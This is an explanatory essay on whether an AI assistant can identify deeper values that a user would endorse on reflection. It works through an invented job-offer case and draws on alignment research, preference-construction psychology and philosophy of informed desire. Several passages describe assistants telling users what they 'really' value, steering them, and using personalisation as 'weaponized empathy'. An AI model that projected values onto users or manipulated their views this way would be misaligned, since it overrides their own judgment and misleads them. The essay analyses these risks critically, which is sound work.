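# Whether AI can identify deeper values that a user would endorse on reflection, and how such reframing should be judged

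## What does it mean for an AI to see a deeper value than the one a user states?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to produce text in response to what a person types. Many people ask them for life advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to roughly 639,000 from unique users, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their personal life. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 26% of these were about work and careers and 12% were about relationships.

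People seeking advice sometimes ask how to get one thing when the rest of what they say suggests that something else matters more to them. How an AI assistant should respond in such cases is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that if a model can see deeper values that apply in a situation, and the user would agree with them, it can give a response that "reframes the situation in a positively surprising way". The paper argues against the narrower aim of alignment with operator intent, which means building a system that does what the person directing it says, because that person may not know everything that matters in the situation or all the ways a model could respond. It suggests that a broad collection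 of human values might fill this gap, and proposes gathering one by having a chatbot interview people.

The claim depends on three conditions: a suitable value has to exist, the model has to identify it, perhaps from a few lines of text, and the user has to be someone who would agree with it, which is a weaker requirement than actual agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans what a model should consider when it answers contentious questions, but they did not test any of these conditions on users seeking advice. They left training a model to later work and wrote that they did not yet know whether users would prefer the result.

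The values in the proposal come from other people. The model would bring to the user what many others have learned to care about in similar situations. So the deeper value might be one the user already holds but hasn't stated, or one the user doesn't yet hold but would adopt on hearing it. The claim covers both, although identifying a value the user already holds is quite different from predicting one the user would adopt.

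### An invented job offer

In an invented case, a user tells an assistant about a job offer in another city that pays much more than their present job. The user mentions in passing that their partner wants to stay where they live now, then asks for help negotiating the highest possible salary. Here are three replies.

- Reply A helps with the salary: typical pay for the role, an opening figure, what to say if the employer will not move.
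- Reply B gives the same help and then asks whether the move itself is settled, since the user mentioned that their partner wants to stay.
- Reply C tells the user that what they really care about is the relationship, and steers the answer towards that.

### Requests, preferences and values

The *stated request* is what the user asks for, in the user's own terms. Here it is help in getting the highest salary. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Gabriel illustrates the risk of following instructions with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. Reply A follows the user's instruction and very likely the intention behind it as well. If Reply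 A is missing something, it is one of the later items on Gabriel's list.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, with no reason attached. The user prefers the new job at a high salary to the same job at a lower one, but that ranking doesn't show why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which someone puts career ahead of relationships and the ranking looks identical whether it comes from the person's own ambition or from social pressure. Preferences are still evidence of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so a preference can serve as a proxy for a value without being what an AI system should aim at.

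A *value* is something a person treats as worth upholding for its own sake and uses to judge options. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor, who defines values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. In their example, you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, and you want it to be open and to allow the intimacy you value in friendship. Only the second criterion is a value. In the job case, a high salary is usually instrumental, and the value behind it might be independence, security, or doing right by one's family.

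A one-word name can cover several different values. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore describe a value by what a person attends to when choosing, and they show that "honesty" then splits into several. One person attends to how strong the evidence is for what they say, another to chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky. "The relationship" in Reply C is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean living in the same city, keeping a promise, or making large decisions together, and a couple who decide together to move have fully honoured the last of these.

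Writers on alignment do not share one vocabulary for values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that they rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and that neither is necessarily stable or easy to draw out by asking. Gabriel uses "values" more broadly, for what an individual or a society sees as good or bad and thinks ought to be promoted. In what follows, a user's values are the user's own, not society's. They differ from what Gabriel calls interests, meaning what is objectively best for a person. Someone might defend Reply C on the ground that close relationships are good for people. That may be true, but it is a claim about this user's interests, while Reply C makes a claim about what the user cares about.

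### What makes a value deeper

A *deeper value* is an unstated value, relevant to the situation, that would explain or correct the user's stated request. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who expresses an interest in "healthy living". An assistant could treat this as a target and try to improve the user's biomarkers. Or it could ask which parts of health the user cares about, and perhaps learn that the user wants vitality and joy in physical activity, which would explain the request and change the plan.

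A deeper value can be understood as what Klingefjord and colleagues call a wiser value, which need not be nobler or more important in life generally. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by it, they no longer need to choose by the other. This is because the wiser value clarified what was really important about the other or balanced it with other things that matter. They distinguish this gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. For example, participants considering a question about a boy who will not do his homework saw a link between instilling discipline and igniting curiosity, since both serve something like a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. They saw no such link between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family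 environment because, although both are important, neither explains the other.

In the job offer example, if the user wants the top salary because years of debt have left them longing for security, then security is deeper than salary in the required sense. Recognizing this might show that a permanent contract matters more than the last few per cent of pay. The relationship is deeper than the salary only if a similar link exists, for instance if the user wanted the money for a home for the two of them. Without such a link, Reply C replaces one concern with another, and its use of the word "really" is unjustified. The relationship may still deserve the user's attention, but as another thing they care about.

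*Endorsement on reflection* means that the user accepts a value after thinking it over under stated conditions. The user might take a week, talk to their partner, compare rents in the two cities, and conclude that living together matters more to them than the raise. The conditions matter because a user who types "yes, you're right" ten seconds after Reply C has agreed with very little reflection. Gabriel's informed preferences, what a person would want if rational and informed, raise the same difficulty. He points out that to find them, someone has to choose a corrective filter and apply it to the preferences they observe.

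### What counts as a reframing

A *reframing* is a reply that acknowledges the user's concern and presents the situation in terms of another value or question. Reply B does this lightly and Reply C heavily. This definition is close to the one in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). *Values in the Wild* sorts Claude's responses to users' values into grades of support and resistance, and gives reframing its own label. In one example, a user expresses religious and nationalist pride. The assistant respects the faith and the wish to preserve a culture, deliberately drops the confrontational part, and redirects the user's energy towards service to humanity. The example is uncomfortable because nothing in it suggests that the user wanted the confrontational part dropped. Calling a reply a reframing describes what it does, without implying that it was welcome or justified.

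People often reframe each other's goals. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from a longboarder who wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A human adviser replied that the longboarder sounded like a normal, healthy person and that fear is a good ally. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. Cheng and colleagues call answers like GPT-4o's "accepting framing", and models at the time gave them more often than people did. They also say that they do not treat the human answer as the correct one, which is sensible because some longboarders do just want to regain their confidence.

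Reframing can be confused with other kinds of reply, such as refusals and factual corrections. Reply B gives all the help the user asked for, so it isn't a refusal. Reply C is closer to a refusal than its warm tone suggests, because it cuts back the salary advice to make room for other material. A factual correction changes what the user believes but not their aim. For example, a reply might point out that rent in the new city would take half the raise and suggest asking for more.

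Asking for missing details, such as the present salary or whether there are other offers, serves the request as the user stated it. Reply B's question about whether the user is willing to turn the job down is a borderline case. An assistant might ask it without considering deeper values, because a person who can turn down an offer is in a stronger negotiating position. The question becomes a reframing when the answer could change what the user wants help with.

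Of the concepts close to reframing, persuasion is the hardest to separate from it. A persuader wants the user to reach a particular conclusion, while a reframing can leave the conclusion open. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language model use can disempower people, tries to distinguish the two in its instructions for classifying conversations. Helping someone articulate a value they already held but had not fully examined does not count as disempowering. Neither does a change of mind, if the user has thought over the AI's perspective and feels that the new view represents them. Inappropriate adoption of the AI's values does count. These criteria mostly concern what the user thinks and feels, so nobody can apply them by reading the AI's reply alone. Edelman and colleagues' open questions include how to reliably tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

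### A true claim and an acceptable one

Reply C raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether its claim about the user is true. The second is whether it is acceptable to make that claim to this person, on this evidence, in this way.

"What you really care about is the relationship" is true only if three claims hold: the user values the relationship, the relationship bears on this decision, and it matters more to the user than whatever the salary stands for. The remark about the partner supports the first two claims reasonably well but gives almost no support to the third.

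Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule and recorded only the values that users stated. If a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground said that the reunion should strengthen family bonds, they would record "family bonds", but they would not infer a concern for economic inclusivity from the mention of cost. They adopted the rule to protect privacy. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that infers people's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto them, and the rule also guards against this. Under the rule, 54.9% of the conversations that called for subjective judgment contained no value stated by the user. An assistant that talks about a user's deeper values will therefore often be guessing unless it asks.

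If the relationship does come first for this user, and they would say so after a week's thought, then Reply C is true. It is still a poor way to treat someone, because it rests on one passing remark, tells the user what they value, and leaves too little room for the help they came for.

Suppose instead that the couple have talked for months and agreed to spend two years away, using the higher salary to pay for a home when they return. The partner would still rather stay but has accepted the plan. The hunch behind Reply B, that the move might be open, is wrong. A question alone makes no claim, so for a stricter test, suppose Reply B also says that the partner's wishes may matter more to the user than the last few thousand in pay. In this version of the story, that claim is false. It is still hard to object to, because it refers to something the user said and is worded as a possibility, and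 the user can dismiss it in a few words and carry on with the salary advice already in the reply.

The little direct evidence on how an AI should present a reframing points the same way. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied AI-written reframings that offered people new interpretations of their own situations, a somewhat different task from naming their values. One participant said they would "definitely not go for it" if the AI presented a single thing they had to do, but would be more receptive to several options. Another accepted the AI's framing as one valid interpretation among many.

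Gentle wording makes a claim easier to accept whether or not it is true, so a user's acceptance of a reframing doesn't show that it is accurate. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports an interview study in which 20 participants saw charts of their values as inferred by a language model, next to charts of the values they had reported themselves. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, and the paper concludes that the AI had reshaped how participants saw themselves. It warns of "weaponized empathy", in which the memory and personalisation that make an assistant feel helpful become means of persuasion.

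Reply A makes no claim about the user's values, so it cannot get them wrong. It is the best of the three replies if the couple have settled the matter, because it is the shortest, but if they have not, it efficiently helps the user towards a move they may regret. The assistant cannot tell from the message whether they have settled it. This uncertainty favours Reply B, whose question adds one sentence for a settled user and might matter a good deal to an unsettled one. The argument depends on the remark about the partner, without which the same question would look like prying.

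## Are deeper values there to be found, or are they made in the asking?

Reply C tells the user with the job offer that what they really care about is the relationship. But the user may never have compared the relationship with whatever the salary stands for. If so, there may be no fact about which matters more to them until someone asks, and the wording of the question may affect the answer.

Psychologists have good evidence that people's stated preferences shift with the question. Whether this threatens deeper values depends on what makes a value deep.

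### Wanting, and judging what one wants

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt compares two addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, while the other doesn't care which desire he acts on. If both take the drug, someone who only watched their behaviour would see no difference.

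On this account, an assistant looks deeper when it asks which desires the user wants to act on. But a second-order desire is still a desire. A person can pick up the wish to be less ambitious from a partner's complaints, or the wish to be more ambitious from colleagues, and being about another desire doesn't make either wish more their own. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with one side of a conflict between desires. That helps when someone has made up their mind, but people who ask for advice often haven't.

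Charles Taylor, the philosopher whose definition of values Klingefjord and colleagues adopted, looked instead at how people judge their desires. Someone choosing between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains can ask which they want more. Taylor calls it strong evaluation when a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, using words like "brave", "petty" or "cowardly". *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to a 1976 paper, which Taylor revised as "What is Human Agency?" in 1985. A user who weighs the job offer in this way might think that leaving would be a betrayal, or that staying would be timid. Depth in this sense has little to do with how strongly someone feels, since people can have intense cravings that they consider worthless.

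Strong evaluation is close to caring about something for its own sake, but you can want an ice cream for its own sake without thinking the desire is worthy. To tell an end from a means, it helps to imagine reaching the further purpose by another route. If an inheritance cleared the user's debts and the raise then stopped mattering, the raise was a means to security. The user can try this thought experiment in a minute, but an assistant that has seen just one message can only guess the result.

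Taylor also thought that nobody can do without strong evaluation. *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) examines his claim that a person with no such framework would be in what he called an identity crisis. If he is right, every user has a framework deeper than their requests, but it may not rank a particular job against a particular relationship.

### Putting a value into words

Taylor's other claim is harder to reconcile with the idea that values are simply there to be found. Much of what matters to people starts as a vague sense of importance, and he argued that putting it into words changes it. He describes a man struggling with his weight who at first sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. Someone then talks him into seeing it as a question of how to get the most satisfaction overall. The man now experiences the struggle differently, because giving in no longer feels degrading.

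Taylor still thought some descriptions are better than others. People can describe their own motives in shallow or self-deceiving ways, and a better description can correct this. A person who says "I was calling it prudence, but I was afraid" has changed how they see themselves, and the new description may also be more accurate.

Suppose an assistant tells the user that taking the job would mean abandoning their partner. The user may feel a vague unease that fits this description but might fit "we haven't talked about this enough" equally well, which would be a much smaller problem. The phrase the user adopts will affect what they feel next, so the assistant bears some responsibility for its choice of words even when the user agrees with them.

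### The same people, asked in two ways

The psychological evidence began with gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants chose between two bets, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A typical pair, in chips worth 25 cents, was:

- a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
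- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet pays 9 chips on average, and participants chose the two about equally often. But they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot, so their preference changed depending on whether they were choosing or pricing.

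Slovic argues that the two tasks draw attention to different things. People who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, while people who choose give more weight to the chances of winning. The reversals would matter less if they disappeared when people took more care. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate them with experiments designed to address thirteen possible criticisms, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them, in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. People rarely get that kind of practice with decisions such as whether to move to another city.

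Bets may tell us little about values, since the casino participants presumably wanted money throughout and were only unsure which bet was the better way to get it. A later study that Slovic reports is closer to the cases at issue here. Participants compared an improvement in air quality with an upgraded computer. In 41% of cases they chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to look for reasons when choosing, and to find nobler ones for preferring clean air, but to think of what computers cost when setting a price.

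Anyone who wants an assistant to ask people what really matters to them should worry that the question may shape the answer. "What matters most to you here?" invites a nobler answer, so a user weighing a job offer against a relationship may well say the relationship. The same user might name a figure if asked that same evening, "How much more would they have to pay for the move to be worth it?" The first answer sounds deeper, perhaps because of how the question was worded.

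Still, the study doesn't show that the participants had no values. They could have cared about both clean air and owning a good computer all along, and the question may have changed only how much weight they gave each. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept that people hold strong values about things that nobody buys or sells, such as natural places, but say that people lack a ready-made price for them. They advise survey designers to work as architects, who help people build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one.

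In his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Baruch Fischhoff set out a range of positions on how settled people's values are. At one end, people have a settled answer to almost any question about what they want, and a careful interviewer only has to collect it. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out everything more specific when someone asks. Fischhoff thought that the topic makes a large difference. People are more likely to have settled views on matters they know from experience, have had reason to think about, and can consider without a conflict between their different roles. On unfamiliar matters, the question has more influence on the answer.

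In the job offer example, the user probably knows what it is like to live with their partner and to worry about money, but they may have no experience of trading one for the other.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

One response to findings like Slovic's is to treat the inconsistency as error. In this view, people have true preferences, but inattention, ignorance or weak self-control keeps them from choosing accordingly. An adviser should therefore work out what the person would choose without these faults. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this purifying preferences, and something like it underlies the "nudge" policies of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, which aim to make people better off as judged by themselves. It is also a tempting way to defend Reply C, by arguing that the user asked about salary because it was on their mind and would have asked about the relationship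 if they had been thinking more clearly.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this assumes a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. The paper starts from cases in which it is hard to say which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. At least one figure looks unreasonable, but the experiment doesn't show which.

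Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he can reason perfectly and still have no preference. He still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and they can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it. So an adviser who corrected every error in Joe's reasoning might still find no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

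They concede that some choices are clearly mistakes. Households that pay more than they need to for identical electricity have surely made one, because everyone can agree that the cheaper tariff is better. There is no such agreement about how to rank a career against a relationship.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner chooser. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. It seems safe to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational, and the evidence for this all comes from her ordinary psychology. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues' reply to him, did not settle the matter.

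Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, gives Hausman's reply a firmer basis. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fitted together, with as few changes as possible. This definition doesn't require a hidden reasoner. The woman with the sugar binges intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, so the smallest change is to drop her intention to eat cake.

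That is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but Beck acknowledges that there may be several ways to make someone consistent, all equally close to how they are now. The user with the job offer could put security first and ask their partner to accept two years apart, or put living together first and accept a tighter budget. Both versions are consistent, and the message doesn't show that either is closer to the actual user. An assistant can fairly point out that the two aims conflict, but if it says which one the user "really" holds, it is choosing between the two versions for them.

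### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with how economists and engineers represent what people want. They propose "thick models of value", which include some account of what a value is and how values relate to each other. Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty and courage "thick" because they both describe and evaluate.

They first criticize the preference ordering, which gives a ranking without the reasons behind it. They argue that purifying the ranking doesn't help much, because someone still has to decide what counts as full information or as a distortion, and the ranking can't settle that. At best, purification removes obviously distorted preferences.

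They also criticize plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction alone doesn't settle whether the assistant should supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or only explain the concepts. Text also allows slogans, and it can hide the assistant's own influence, because after a long conversation it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what the user merely accepted from the assistant. They think follow-up questions only postpone the problem, because an assistant that doesn't know what counts as a value can't tell when it has an adequate answer.

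In place of these, Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of structure, which designers can combine:

- Limit what can count as a value. One version admits only things that are part of living well, which excludes mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- Tie values to practice, for instance by requiring that a person formed them while facing a real moral situation.
- Check that a value has some general use, as honesty does for many people in many circumstances.
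- Ask whether one value improves on another, by correcting an error in it or by covering more. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each should give way.

They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without deciding what they say. Most of it is still theory, and they list the lack of working examples among its weaknesses.

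Does such a structure discover values or impose a theory of them? Edelman and colleagues make a strong case that a theory is unavoidable. An interviewer could ask a person about infinitely many comparisons and has to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, you might ask about keeping a promise under pressure, but you would only think of that question if you already had some idea of what integrity is. Since every method of asking relies on assumptions, it is better to state them.

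The reply shows that some theory is unavoidable, but not that this one is neutral. A rule about what form a value must take can also determine which values a system accepts. Suppose a trader is proud of her fortune for its own sake. A system that treats wealth as a means will press her to name something else, such as mastery or independence. She may find that she meant one of these all along, or she may name one only because the system won't accept her true answer.

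The "healthy living" example has the same weakness. The assistant asks a sensible question, but Edelman and colleagues present the good outcome as the assistant learning that the user means "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". Many people do want to live as long as possible, perhaps to see their grandchildren grow up. If the question leaves room for that answer, the structure has helped the assistant discover what the user values, but if every answer leads to vitality and joy, the assistant has supplied the value itself.

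For the fourth kind of structure, "discovery" is an incomplete description in any case, because a person who moves from honesty and tact to respect may never have thought in terms of respect before. They have gained a new value, and their old values explain why it suits them.

### What an assistant would be doing

These views give an assistant different tasks. If values are there to be found, an assistant that names one is making a claim about the user, and the evidence for that claim is what the user has already said and done. For example, if the user has turned down two promotions to stay near their partner, the assistant can cite that as good evidence that the relationship matters to them.

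If Taylor is right about articulation, the user and the assistant make the value together from something the user already half feels. Accuracy still matters, because a description can fit the feeling badly. But several may fit, so an assistant does better to offer more than one and let the user change the words. Asking "Is it the distance that bothers you, or that you haven't decided this together?" leaves the user more to do than a verdict about the relationship would.

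If the question creates the preference, there was no earlier preference for the assistant to identify. This is the most difficult possibility for Klingefjord and colleagues' proposal, since a user might agree with a "deeper value" that a different question would not have produced. The assistant could still be useful, because people have to decide somehow and it can help them build a preference that takes account of the facts and that they can live with. But it would be misleading to present the result as something the user wanted all along.

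The evidence suggests that one conversation can involve all of these. The user's love for their partner almost certainly existed before the conversation. Their unease about the move may have existed too, in a form that several descriptions would fit. The part most likely to be missing is the ranking in Reply C, which puts the relationship above financial security. If the user has never compared the two, even someone who could read their mind perfectly could not confirm that ranking.

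## What kind of reflection would count?

Even if the user with the job offer has never compared the relationship with financial security, there may be a fact about which of the two they would put first if they thought it over. Klingefjord and colleagues' claim requires only such a fact. But the user might reach different answers depending on whether they spent a week alone with a spreadsheet, talked to their partner every evening, or read memoirs by people who moved for work.

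### A person, a value and a process

Whether a person would endorse a value on reflection depends on the person, the value and the process of reflection. Describing the process means saying what the person learns, in what order, with whose help and for how long. Without that description, the claim "You would endorse this on reflection" is incomplete, just as "Leeds is further north" is incomplete without saying what Leeds is further north than.

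People who leave r out could mean several things. Let R be the set of processes that they would accept as reasonable.

- Endorsement under *some* process: at least one process in R would lead p to endorse v.
- Endorsement under *most* processes: more than half of the processes in R would do so, on some way of counting them.
- Endorsement under *all* processes: every process in R would do so.

Endorsement under some process is a weak standard, because the same person might endorse a value after one process and its rival after another. An assistant that knows only that a value meets this standard can only say "you might come to see it this way." Two rival values can't both be endorsed under most processes, but someone has to decide how to count processes, and it isn't obvious whether a week of conversations is one process or a hundred. Requiring endorsement under all processes avoids the counting,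 but then a single eccentric process in R can rule out a value. All three standards also depend on what R contains. If it includes hypnosis, almost any value will be endorsed under some process, and almost none will be endorsed under all of them.

### When the order of two arguments decides

Suppose the user hears two good arguments. The fairness argument is that their partner has already moved once for the user's career, and the security argument is that debt has caused most of the couple's quarrels. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the user gives to staying. The user starts at w = 0.5 and will stay if w ends above 0.5 or take the job if it ends below. The fairness argument moves w halfway to 1, and the security argument moves it halfway to 0.

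If the user hears about fairness first, w rises to 0.75, then falls to 0.375, and they take the job. If they hear about security first, w falls to 0.25, then rises to 0.625, and they stay. The user reaches opposite conclusions depending on the order, despite giving both arguments their full attention each time.

More reflection doesn't solve this. If the user keeps going over the arguments in turn, w eventually alternates between about two thirds and one third, so the decision depends on when they stop. They could make a rule of weighing both arguments at once, but that is a further choice about how to reflect, and it would leave w at 0.5 because the arguments pull equally hard here.

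Real people don't change their minds this neatly, but the example shows what results the three standards can give. If R contains just the two orders, staying and going are each endorsed under some process, but neither is endorsed under most or all. Now suppose that after either order the user would say they don't want to decide this without their partner. That value passes under all processes, but it is less specific than the ranking in Reply C. This pattern is probably common, because a broad value leaves so much open that a user can keep it through many changes of argument.

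### Ideal advisers

Some philosophers have tried to specify r by describing an ideal process of reflection. If R contains only that process, the three standards give the same result.

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, without pressure from other people's values. Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for him. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that what people have reason to do depends on what their fully rational selves would want them to do. For Smith, being fully rational includes making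 one's desires fit together, and when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that fully rational people would come to want the same things in the same circumstances.

These theories face the question of why they should idealise desires at all. They hold that a person's good depends on their desires, so there seems to be no independent fact that better desires would reflect more accurately. The philosopher David Enoch contrasts this with a watch. People charge its battery so that it will show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch.

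Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with an ice-cream tasting. The organisers might have tasters cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order of the samples. They don't need to know which flavour will win, because they are only trying to give each taster an accurate impression of each one. Similarly, information helps people want an option as it really is rather than as they falsely imagine it. This is a good defence of telling the user about rents and working hours in the new city. It gives much less support to an assistant that claims to know how the user would rank the two lives once they knew the facts.

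Sobel himself had earlier raised one of the best-known objections to ideal advisers. To compare lives accurately, an adviser has to know what each would be like, but having some experiences can prevent the adviser from knowing what others would be like. Someone who has had many first kisses cannot learn what one of them would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limits these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things. For example, two years apart from a partner matter partly because people's lives are short.

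Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions who the adviser would be. She considers choices that would make us different people with different loves and hates, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. An adviser who had absorbed all of these lives might have a character quite unlike the user's, and it isn't clear why the user should accept that adviser's judgment. J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently as a table of figures or as a story, and that Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't pick out one correct way to present them.

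Defenders can require less information. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate imagination rather than knowledge of everything. A user choosing between two cities doesn't need to sample every possible life. Railton can also say that his adviser advises the actual person, in that person's circumstances, and so need not recommend the adviser's own tastes. These replies make the theories more usable, but they don't answer Velleman's objection, because even two lives can be described in many ways. Loeb (1995) concluded that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach. Sobel still thinks that informed desires give the most plausible account of well-being, though he helped build the case against it.

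### Extrapolating what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a version for AI in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Acting for all of humanity is a much larger task than answering one user, but both require someone to specify how to extrapolate what people would want.

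In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that nothing settles for a person which kind of reflection counts. He considers choosing the process without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by giving them full information. But a human with full information would be a strange creature. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. Such a being might know all the facts and still find, like SuperReasoner choosing between cake and fruit, that they don't settle what to want.

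Letting people instead reflect in whatever way they now favour raises problems, because they are often torn about how to reflect and may favour a bad method, such as one that shuts out new information early. Asking which method they would favour if they were already idealised is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. This question also does little to rule out bad methods, since a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing.

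One reply is that reasonable processes might converge, or at least agree on a lot. Carlsmith accepts that some things, such as devoting his life to eating bricks, would be mistakes for him on any plausible process. Where the processes diverge, he suggests treating the various ideal selves as possible advisers and letting the person choose how far to listen to them. Alex Horne similarly argues that our actual self is free to choose which ideal self has authority. If they are right, an assistant can tell a user what enough reflection might lead them to think, but it can't use this to override the user, who decides how much it matters.

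### Judging one step at a time

In Charles Taylor's account of practical reasoning, people can often show that one view improves on another without knowing which view is best. They do this by examining the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if it clears up a contradiction or confusion in the old view, or takes account of something important that the old view left out.

In one of Taylor's examples, a man resents a woman and so is unsure whether he loves her. He assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that this is false, he realises that he does love her. He can be confident that he now understands himself better, because he knows which confusion he has got rid of. He doesn't have to imagine what he would think with unlimited information.

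Taylor's test also helps with the two arguments. Each argument points out something the user had overlooked, so each step is partly a gain, whichever comes first. But after hearing the second argument, the user finds the first much less persuasive, even though the second hasn't shown that the first was mistaken. The test therefore supports taking both fairness and security seriously, but it doesn't support either final ranking.

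It also separates two of the replies to the job offer. Reply B points to something the user may have left out, and the user can say whether they did. Reply C would need to identify a mistake in the user's concern for salary, and it doesn't.

### A convert who reports a gain

The hardest test of Taylor's approach is someone who has changed for the worse and sincerely describes it as an improvement. For example, a skilful political group recruits a man by first telling him something true, that he works too much and neglects his friends. Over the next year, the recruiters fill his evenings, discourage him from seeing his family and teach him that doubt is a kind of fear. He now says his love for his family was only a dread of being alone, and that he has stopped lying to himself.

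His story has exactly the form Taylor describes, so his own report isn't enough. We also need to ask whether the change removed a real error. Recognising that he overworked was a gain. The claim that he never loved his family is separate, and his only evidence for it may be what the group has taught him. His new view also leaves something out, because he no longer hears his family's side and dismisses any doubt before considering it.

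Some cases are less clear. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. A reader who converts will say the book opened their eyes, and their old friends will say it brainwashed them. He discusses one possible warning sign, which is that a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message. The recruiters' methods probably would have. But people who are attached to their home town would also have become attached to another town if they had grown up there, and the novel may work only because of what it says.

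Taylor's test only partly answers this question. Unless the reader can name a mistake in their altruism that the book exposed, they haven't shown that changing their values was an improvement. Applying the test still requires judgment, because people must decide which omissions matter, and an egoist and an altruist may disagree. An assistant that helped change a user's mind is therefore badly placed to certify the change alone. People who knew the user before the change, and who can still disagree with the assistant, are a useful check.

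### Values that take time to learn

Reflection can also fall short because a person doesn't yet understand the value. The philosopher Agnes Callard studies aspiration, in which people work to acquire a value they only partly grasp. Someone who wants to love classical music may take a music class and find the music dull for months. They can't yet give the reasons a music lover would give. Callard calls the reasons they have "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person hasn't fully acquired. A teacher can help, but the student has to do much of the work of acquiring it.

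This complicates any test that looks only at what users endorse now. The user with the job offer might be trying to worry less about money, yet still ask for the highest salary out of habit. If they have told the assistant about this effort, the assistant could reasonably mention it. Without a sign like that, the assistant would be inventing an aspiration for them.

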